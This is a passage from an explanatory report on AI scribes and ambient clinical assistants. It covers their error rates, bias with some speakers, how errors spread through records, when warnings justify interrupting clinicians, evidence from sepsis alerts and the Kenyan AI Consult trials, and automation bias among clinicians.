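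Other studies favour AI notes. In their review of ambient scribes, O'Kane and colleagues report that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness on instruments like the PDQI-9, and that reviewers often prefer them. Notes that score well can still contain frequent errors, since a well-organised note can include false statements. Human records can also be incomplete, and Verma and colleagues note that missing data is particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation.

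The better-controlled comparisons suggest that unedited AI notes are somewhat worse than the notes a person can write with time to concentrate. It is still uncertain whether they are worse than the notes emergency physicians usually write.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Published rates of fabrication run from about 1% to 45%. Much of that range comes from the unit that each evaluation counts.

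| Evaluation | Unit | Share with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's procurement tests | A product, across two simulated visits | 45% |
| Palm and colleagues | A note on a recorded encounter | 31% |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | A draft note from a real outpatient visit | 11.5% |
| Verma and colleagues | A clinical fact from simulated intensive-care rounds | 1.3% to 3.9% |
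| Clinician review cited in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* | A sentence in an AI summary | 1.47% |

The last row comes from a review of nearly 13,000 sentences, which also found an omission rate of 3.45%. At these rates, if errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one fabrication and a 50% chance of at least one omission. A supplier and a critic could therefore describe the same software differently, with one citing fabrications in 1.5% of sentences and the other in 26% of notes.

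Counting the notes that contain a false claim also makes longer notes look less reliable. In tests in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, AI notes contained an average of 36.9 separate claims and clinicians' notes 19.1. If 1% of claims were false in both, about 31% of the AI notes would contain a false claim, compared with about 17% of the clinicians' notes. Counting by note and counting by claim are both valid, since a reader still has to deal with the extra false claims in a longer note, but a hospital comparing products needs to know which method each supplier used.

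#### Any error or a harmful one

Most evaluations count every error, however trivial. In the outpatient evaluation in the third row, physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. The 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes during July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of them. They recorded 64 omissions, 41 fabrications, 33 cases where the scribe included something that didn't belong, and four cases of bias.

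The physicians rated 119 of the 142 errors as mild. The other 23 were more serious and affected at most 6.5% of the notes. An accurate summary of the study could cite either that figure or the nearly one in five notes that had an omission. Both figures are for clinics, and an error that is harmless there may cause harm in an emergency department, where the next decision can be minutes away. The physicians also assessed fewer than one in 20 of their notes, and those may not have been typical.

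#### Simulated or real, before or after editing

In a simulated visit, researchers know exactly what the patient said and can check every line of the note against it, but the actors playing patients may speak more clearly than a frightened person in pain. Notes from real visits are harder to check. The Amsterdam clinic, for example, deletes its recordings a week after the scribe produces the note, so anyone auditing an older note could compare it only with the clinician's memory.

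Clinicians who check notes from memory are especially likely to miss omissions, because they won't notice that a detail is missing if they have forgotten it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited randomly selected notes of their own and reported that fabrications and omissions were infrequent. Such errors may be infrequent, but this method would tend to undercount them.

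Error counts also depend on whether researchers examine a note before or after the physician reviews it. The Ontario evaluators judged what vendors said was unedited output, which measures the software alone. An error count in a signed note depends on both the software and how many of its mistakes the physician caught.

### Patients whose words the software gets wrong

Speech recognition is less accurate for some groups of speakers than for others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved considerably since then, so these error rates are out of date, but the gap between groups may remain.

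More recent evidence on complete notes is consistent with this. TechTarget reports that in the study by Reddy and colleagues, AI scribes performed less consistently than human note-takers when the recorded visits included background noise, speech muffled by face masks, or non-native English speakers. All three can easily occur together in an emergency department.

An AI scribe can support a language without being accurate in it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes in English only, although half also worked in other languages and one supported more than 50. A hospital that buys a scribe for its Mandarin or Punjabi speakers would need evidence of its accuracy in those languages.

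Speech impairments are especially important in emergency care because they can be symptoms. A stroke may slur a patient's words or cause aphasia, a difficulty with finding or understanding words that often leads to long pauses. In 2024, Koenecke and another group of colleagues tested the speech-recognition model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. These phrases were more common with speakers who paused for longer. An AI scribe could make similar errors with breathless or drunk patients, though the test didn't cover them.

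If the software tidies up a patient's speech, the note can also lose symptoms. Suppose a man arrives with a suspected stroke and says "I can't... the, the thing... my arm". A draft that reads "patient reports arm weakness" may be correct about his arm but omit his halting speech, the clearest sign of a stroke in the conversation. The physician would have to notice the speech and document it separately.

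Buyers have not always asked for evidence on these problems. Supply Ontario required scribes to handle diverse accents, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that vendors only had to describe how they controlled bias, without submitting test results, and that the criterion was worth 10 of the 530 points. Supply Ontario also required scribes to warn the user when they fail to process part of a conversation. These warnings help catch gaps, but they don't help when the software mishears a patient and records the error as fact.

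Differences in accuracy also make the benefits uneven. If drafts are worse for patients with strong accents, physicians must either spend longer correcting those notes or accept more mistakes in them. A department could report that it saves a good amount of time on average, while the patients who were already hardest to understand get the least reliable records.

### How one wrong line spreads

Many other documents draw on the note, so an error in it can persist after the visit. Suppose Ruth's physician wonders aloud whether she has a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and rules it out, but the draft lists it as a diagnosis and the physician signs it.

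The line could then spread to other records. A referral letter to a cardiologist repeats the diagnosis. Billing staff, or software that suggests codes, add the code for a clot to the hospital's claim. When Ruth comes back in the spring with a cough, the next physician copies her medical history from the old note. Decision-support software then counts a previous clot as a risk factor, as some standard scoring systems for lung clots do, and recommends a scan she doesn't need. By this point the clot appears in three or four documents, which look like independent confirmation even though they all come from one remark.

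An omission is harder to notice as it spreads. If the blood thinner is missing from the emergency note, it will also be missing from the letter and the next history, so the documents won't contradict each other.

Scribes that read the EHR can both prevent and spread such errors. Meijer and de Jong explain that their scribe can match a spoken "diuretic" with the patient's actual prescription, furosemide 20 mg once a day, which a scribe working from audio alone can't do. They found that notes improved when the model had more of the record. But a scribe with this access can also copy old mistakes into each new draft. Ruth's medicine list is wrong, for example, so a scribe that relied on it over the conversation might leave out the blood thinner she had just mentioned.

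New features create more ways for errors to spread. The Amsterdam system can suggest orders from the conversation, so a misheard drug name could end up in a proposed prescription as well as in the note. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that several vendors in Canada are adding functions such as billing support, automatic form-filling and summaries for the next visit. These functions reuse existing text, often where readers can no longer see who said it or in what context. Correcting the original note later won't correct a letter or claim that the hospital has already sent.

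Nobody knows how often this happens. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, point out that copying and pasting already fills records with long, repetitive notes, and that it is unclear whether AI scribes will make this better or worse. They also cite a warning that no system collects data on how many clinical errors or patient injuries result from using scribes. If Ruth had an unnecessary scan because the draft mentioned a clot she never had, her hospital would probably record the scan without tracing it to the draft.

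## When should an assistant interrupt, and do its warnings improve care?

An ambient assistant should interrupt when the harm a warning is likely to prevent outweighs the distraction it causes. Many hospital warnings don't meet this standard because most of them are false and staff learn to ignore them. In a large randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in 2025, clinicians who received background warnings from an LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no significant improvement in patients' outcomes.

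### A rule for interrupting

The rule comes from research on office software. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The program should act only when acting has a higher average utility, weighted by probability, than not acting. Horvitz uses p* for the probability of the user wanting help at which the two averages are equal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that start work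 by themselves, still bases its account of timing on this research.

A warning about a medical error fits the same scheme. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, a the chance that the warning changes what the clinician does, b the harm avoided if it does, and c the cost of interrupting. If a visit with no problem and no warning counts as zero, the other three outcomes are:

- no problem, but a warning: −c
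- a real problem and no warning: −b
- a real problem and a warning: −c − (1 − a) × b, because the clinician may still make the mistake

Without a warning, the average result is −p × b. With one, it is −c − p × (1 − a) × b. The second is better when

p × a × b > c

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that Ruth still takes her blood thinner, and a warning has an 80% chance of making the physician change the ibuprofen order. The department would spend 100 minutes of a physician's time to avoid the risk of bleeding, and reading the warning takes two. The left side is 0.6 × 0.8 × 100, or 48 minutes, which is more than two, so the assistant should warn. It should warn even if it were only 3% sure, because the threshold p* is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%.

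Now suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the note lacks Ruth's smoking history, there is a 30% chance that the physician would add it if interrupted, and the benefit of adding it is worth two minutes. The left side is only 0.57 minutes, so the assistant should mark the draft without interrupting, even though it is very likely right about the omission.

The numbers are invented, and in practice b is the hardest to set because someone has to decide how many minutes of attention a bleed is worth. The rule also leaves out the harm done when a clinician follows a false warning, which is a form of over-reliance on AI. That harm would have to be included in c.

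*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's model doesn't allow for a user who fails to answer in time, which weakens the case for LookOut's middle option, asking a question when p is uncertain. When waiting can make things worse, the assistant can't decide just by comparing p with a threshold. An emergency physician may leave for the resuscitation room just as the question appears, so the assistant would need to be able to ask someone else.

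### How time pressure changes each term

Time pressure makes p harder to estimate. Early in a visit the record is nearly empty, and a strange value may be a data error. Engineers faced the same problem with Vista, software that helped staff at NASA's Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a reposted paper from the 1990s, explain that Vista's models included sensor failures, so an odd pressure reading could mean a broken gauge. An assistant in an emergency department would similarly need to estimate the chance that it had misheard Ruth.

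The chance of changing the action, a, depends on when the warning arrives. Horvitz and Barry show that revealing information has no value if it doesn't change the best action. A warning is useless if the physician is already deleting the ibuprofen order or if Ruth has already swallowed the tablet. A hurried physician may also dismiss a warning without reading it.

The harm avoided, b, is often larger in an emergency and shrinks with delay. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), also a reposted paper from the 1990s, measures the value of an alert relative to when the person would have found out without it. If Ruth's physician checks the results screen every ten minutes, an alert brings news of a result at most ten minutes sooner. That matters little for a normal troponin but could matter a great deal for a dangerously high potassium level, which can stop the heart.

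Interruptions also do more harm in an emergency department. *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that emergency physicians spend 37.5 minutes of each hour responsible for three or more patients at once, compared with 0.9 minutes for primary care physicians. An interruption about one patient can therefore make a physician lose track of the others. Long warnings also delay treatment because they take time to read. Vista dealt with this by expanding the display for the engine in trouble while keeping every panel in its usual place, so that its users didn't have to search.

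An assistant can lower c by waiting for a better moment. Horvitz and colleagues used the calendar, the sound in the room and the programs in use to estimate what a computer user was doing, and gave each activity its own cost of interruption. They also suggested combining several messages into one alert. In an emergency department, minor warnings could wait until the physician sits down to finish the note, but the ibuprofen warning has to appear before the order goes through.

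### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose clinicians make a dangerous error in 20 of 1,000 encounters. A detector catches 90% of these errors and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other 980 encounters. It produces 18 true warnings and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is only about 16% (18 of 116).

The share of warnings that are correct is so low because dangerous errors are rare. If clinicians made 100 such errors in 1,000 encounters, the same detector would give 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so half would be correct. A supplier that tests its product on difficult cases can therefore report a much better figure than a hospital will see.

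Under the rule above, a 16% chance of a real problem can justify a warning. If the harm is worth 100 minutes and the interruption takes two, the warning is worthwhile as long as clinicians act on at least 13% of the true ones. But clinicians who have just dismissed five false warnings are less likely to read the sixth. This tendency to ignore warnings after receiving many unhelpful ones is called alert fatigue. A false warning therefore takes two minutes and also lowers *a*, the chance that clinicians act on a true warning, for every warning after it. A designer who applies the rule to one warning at a time will miss this second effect.

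For this reason, a less sensitive detector can prevent more harm. The second column below shows a hypothetical detector that finds 60% of dangerous errors and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| In 1,000 encounters with 20 dangerous errors | 90% sensitive, 10% false alarms | 60% sensitive, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 18 | 12 |
| False warnings | 98 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 16% | 55% |
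| Errors prevented if clinicians act on 90% of true warnings | 16 | 11 |
| Errors prevented if clinicians act on 30% of true warnings | 5 | 4 |

If clinicians respond equally to both detectors, the more sensitive one prevents more errors. If its false alarms lead them to respond to only 30% of its warnings, while they still respond to 90% of the quieter detector's, it prevents about five errors and the quieter one about 11. A hospital can't tell which detector is better from accuracy alone, because that also depends on how staff respond to each after a few weeks of use.

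### What sepsis alerts have shown

Hospitals learned much of this from warnings about sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Delaying antibiotics can be fatal, so b is large. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a US supplier of EHRs, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold the paper examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it.

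Many of the correct alerts would also have told clinicians something they already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. A 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues at the same university found a related problem. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians were already worried. Epic had meanwhile revised its model, so these figures may not describe the current version.

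Other sepsis alerts have done better. Adams and colleagues (2022) found that, at five US hospitals using a system called TREWS, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. However, a quick response may reflect a better-staffed ward or a more obvious illness. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two San Diego emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. They compared periods before and after, so other changes in care could have contributed.

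A randomised trial on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia provides stronger evidence. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis screening in 45 wards in a random order and analysed about 60,000 patients. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with screening, after adjustment. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so a useful warning doesn't need an advanced model. The trial didn't cover emergency departments, where staff know less about each patient and an infection may have only just begun.

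### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult checks almost everything a clinician types, whereas a sepsis alert checks for one condition. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. It counts as an ambient assistant because it monitors the record throughout the visit and responds without a request. It doesn't listen to the conversation, and it can only give warnings.

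Penda had already tried other designs. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that fixed decision rules, together with other quality-improvement work, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM that gave feedback when an officer clicked a button, but officers used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background.

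#### How the green, yellow and red signals work

The record system sends the text so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o when an officer finishes typing the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model found no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a box that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

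Penda first left out the green tick, and officers sat waiting in case a warning was coming. Timing was harder to get right. Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Replies also slowed down when many officers used the tool at once, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

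Korom and colleagues attribute alert fatigue mainly to how Penda wrote the model's instructions. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because pulse and temperature affect so many later decisions. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable but so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off the next check before the officer had finished typing, which caused a series of pop-ups.

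NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which a yellow signal was enough to prompt a further examination. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and suggested she check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says it is rarely wrong.

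#### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its officers at 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran in a silent trial. The study covered 106 clinicians and, according to its abstract, 39,849 visits. That total seems to contain a slip, because the paper's two groups have 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, with two digits swapped, which would produce the abstract's total. The difference is too small to affect the results.

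A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it. The raters' standard was strict, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

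The ratings can't fully separate better care from better notes. AI Consult asked officers to record missing details, and their notes grew to about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 in the other group. A rater who sees only the record will count an undocumented question as unasked, which may help explain why the largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking. Longer notes alone don't as easily explain the reductions in wrong diagnoses and inappropriate medicines. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

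The study gives a rare measurement of how much a tool's results can change after it is installed. During the first month, officers left a red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the silent group, where nobody could see the signals. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached officers individually, and showed them how their response to red signals compared with that of their peers. By the end, the share had dropped to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the silent group. The reduction in treatment errors had been only 4% in the first month, and could have been zero. Penda was still adjusting the software then, so coaching may not explain all of the later improvement, but a hospital that only installs such a tool shouldn't expect the later results.

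Officers also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which any field's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. A 35% rate still means a pop-up in about one visit in three.

The median visit took longer with AI Consult's warnings, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them. An extra 3.4 minutes per patient would be nearly three times the 73 seconds that Stanford's emergency physicians saved with an AI scribe.

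Patients didn't report a clear benefit. In calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after AI Consult produced several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen. That visit took place early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice caused harm. Two cases can't show that warnings save lives, but in both, the warnings probably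 reached no one, which would make a zero.

#### The randomised trial

A later trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

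The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio of 1 means the odds of failure were the same in both groups, and the interval includes 1, so the effect was not statistically significant.

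Agweyu and colleagues did find improvements in the written record. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Antibiotic prescribing for fever didn't change significantly, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

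#### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw figures make AI Consult look slightly worse, since 2.2% is more than 2.0%, while the adjusted odds ratio makes it look better. This can happen when the two groups have a different mix of patients. In the following invented example, the AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
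| Clinic Y, with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The combined failure rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where failure was more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients mainly with others at the same clinic, so it shows the benefit.

The Kenyan trial assigned officers rather than patients to its two groups, and patient numbers were very uneven between the groups at some clinics. At Zimmerman, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the other group had 401. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer. Higher failure rates at clinics such as Zimmerman would explain the reversal, but confirming this would require the number of failures in each group at each clinic. Differences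 between individual officers could also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the researchers planned for these differences, which the raw figure does not account for, but it is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues also estimate the average effect as five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

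NPR's article reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it wasn't statistically significant. The 23% comes from subtracting the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 from 1. It doesn't describe what happened, because the AI group had more failures than the other group, in both number and percentage. It also omits the uncertainty in the estimate, which ranges from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. It would be more accurate to say that treatment failed in about 2% of patients in each group, and that the adjusted estimate favoured AI Consult but was also compatible with no effect or a slight increase in failures.

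The trial also doesn't rule out that the tool has an effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a warning system. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients get better with little treatment, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes.

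#### The 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly so in 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. It rated the advice neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

The 91.8% reflects the panel's judgment of whether the advice was safe and appropriate, so it isn't a positive predictive value. Advice can be both without being necessary. A suggestion to recheck a temperature, for example, is nearly always safe, whether or not the officer has missed anything. The trial therefore doesn't show how many red alerts corresponded to a dangerous error, the number a department would need for p.

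Penda has about 1,000 visits a day. If a third of them produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe to some degree, its officers would see about 14 such alerts a day.

Officers had to acknowledge the advice in a mandatory pop-up, but they followed it fully in only 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their decision to follow it or not was justified in only 28.4%. Since the panel approved of most of the advice, many of these officers probably should have followed it more closely, although some may have known facts about the patient that weren't in the record.

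### What primary care can tell an emergency department

Some of the lessons from Kenya should carry over to emergency departments. A tool that runs automatically also checks visits in which nobody would have asked for help. Its warnings need to arrive before the clinician has announced a plan, and staff may ignore good warnings until colleagues they trust explain them. Before any alerts interrupt staff, a silent trial can show how often a department would receive a red one.

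The trial's effect on patients can't be applied to emergency departments in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues excluded people who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral. Emergency patients have more to lose from a wrong decision, so b may be much larger than in a clinic where most illnesses get better on their own. But emergency physicians have more training than clinical officers and may make fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult catches. Richard Riley, who also worked on the trial, says the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

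Penda's clinics and emergency departments probably differ most in how disruptive an interruption is. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, but a Penda officer usually finishes with one patient before starting the next. A red box that blocks the screen until someone acknowledges it would be much more disruptive for a physician with seven open patients, especially if it concerned a patient other than the one in front of them. Zhao and colleagues interviewed 11 emergency clinicians about conversations with seriously ill patients. The clinicians wanted help with gathering information and documentation but worried about losing autonomy and human contact. The researchers recommend AI that stays in the background until clinicians want it, which suits a yellow bell better than a red box.

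AI Consult also depends on officers typing while the patient is still there. Some Penda officers used to write their notes later, so the warning came after the patient had collected the medicine, and Penda had to coach them to type during the visit. Emergency physicians often finish notes hours after a decision. A scribe could supply the text sooner, but the warnings would then be based on text that includes the scribe's mistakes.

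A trial in an emergency department might need fewer patients than one in a clinic to detect the same relative improvement, because deaths and unplanned returns are more common among emergency patients.

### Diagnosis on real emergency cases

The most direct evidence that an LLM can recognise serious illness in emergency patients comes from a study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published in *Science* in 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 real patients from the hospital's emergency department. The model proposed diagnoses at three points in each case: triage, the first physician's assessment, and admission. Two experienced physicians did the same from the same text, and two others scored all the answers without knowing which came from the model.

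At triage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, o1 had reached 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available and an emergency physician most needs help. However, the sample was small, and the physicians worked without seeing the patients, which they would never do on a shift. Much newer models are now available, so the exact scores are dated.

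The study did not test a background assistant, because the researchers chose when to ask the model for a diagnosis and no treating clinician received its answers during care. The results bear on p, since a model that diagnoses well should raise fewer false alarms, but they don't measure a or c. For Ruth, a good list of diagnoses at triage would probably have started with a heart attack, which her physician was already testing for. It wouldn't have mentioned her blood thinner, because that wasn't in the record.

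## Can clinicians catch the assistant's errors?

Hospitals and suppliers usually answer concerns about AI errors by saying that a clinician reviews every draft. Clinicians do catch some errors this way, but published studies don't show what share. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that this assurance depends on whether clinicians actually review the drafts and can find the errors. They argue that the evidence on AI scribes doesn't establish either. In experiments with other kinds of clinical AI, people often accepted wrong output.

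### Finding a false statement, an omission or a bad suggestion

Suppose the physician opens Ruth's draft note at the end of the shift. It says she has had no recent surgery, though nobody asked her about it, and it leaves out her blood thinner. It also suggests a strained muscle as the diagnosis and ibuprofen as the treatment.

The sentence about surgery is the easiest to check because the physician can see it on the screen and question it. But physicians ask about surgery so often that, hours later, Ruth's physician may not remember whether the two of them discussed it.

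The missing blood thinner is harder to notice, because the physician has to remember it without a prompt or know from experience what such a note should contain. Experience helps a physician notice an empty medicine list, but a list with five of Ruth's six medicines looks complete. If Ruth mentioned the blood thinner only to the triage nurse, the physician can't remember it because they never heard about it.

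Even a physician who remembers the whole visit may miss the third problem and accept the suggestion of ibuprofen, because it is a reasonable treatment for a strained muscle. To reject it, the physician has to judge Ruth's case independently, which is probably harder after reading the suggestion. The tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking is called automation bias.

Delay makes errors harder to catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the outpatient evaluation described earlier, physicians assessed drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after it. An emergency physician who waits four hours may have seen another woman in her sixties with chest pain, and could misremember something she said as coming from Ruth. Interruptions leave gaps in the physician's memory even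 before any delay, and a tired physician is more likely to skim the draft. Stanford's physicians spent slightly longer on notes after their shifts when they used the scribe, so they probably do some of the review when they are most tired.

Plausible errors were already getting past clinicians before AI scribes existed. *Beyond human ears* cites a case in which dictation software turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

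### Experiments on automation bias

The clearest numbers come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

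| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The exact figures don't apply to a working hospital, which probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The run of correct suggestions at the start is more realistic. A physician who has found nothing wrong in 30 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

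Wrong advice can also leave clinicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below its baseline. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify. Without the recording, clinicians would find it hard to check an assistant's account of what a patient said four hours earlier.

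Clinicians can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians, some of them trained in emergency medicine, to work through written cases with or without an LLM. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't help patients if physicians continued to disregard correct answers, as Kenya's clinical officers often did with red alerts.

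These tests used images or written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test of something closer to an ambient assistant, software that made suggestions during a spoken consultation while the physician was still gathering information. The researchers again saw signs of overreliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no such signs. The researchers used a text classifier to see whether specialists' notes from consultations assisted by the chatbot, PreA, differed from other specialists' notes, and it could barely tell them apart. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians didn't adopt the chatbot's content directly. That seems too strong, because the classifier couldn't detect copying if the chatbot's assessment looked like the physician's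 own. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

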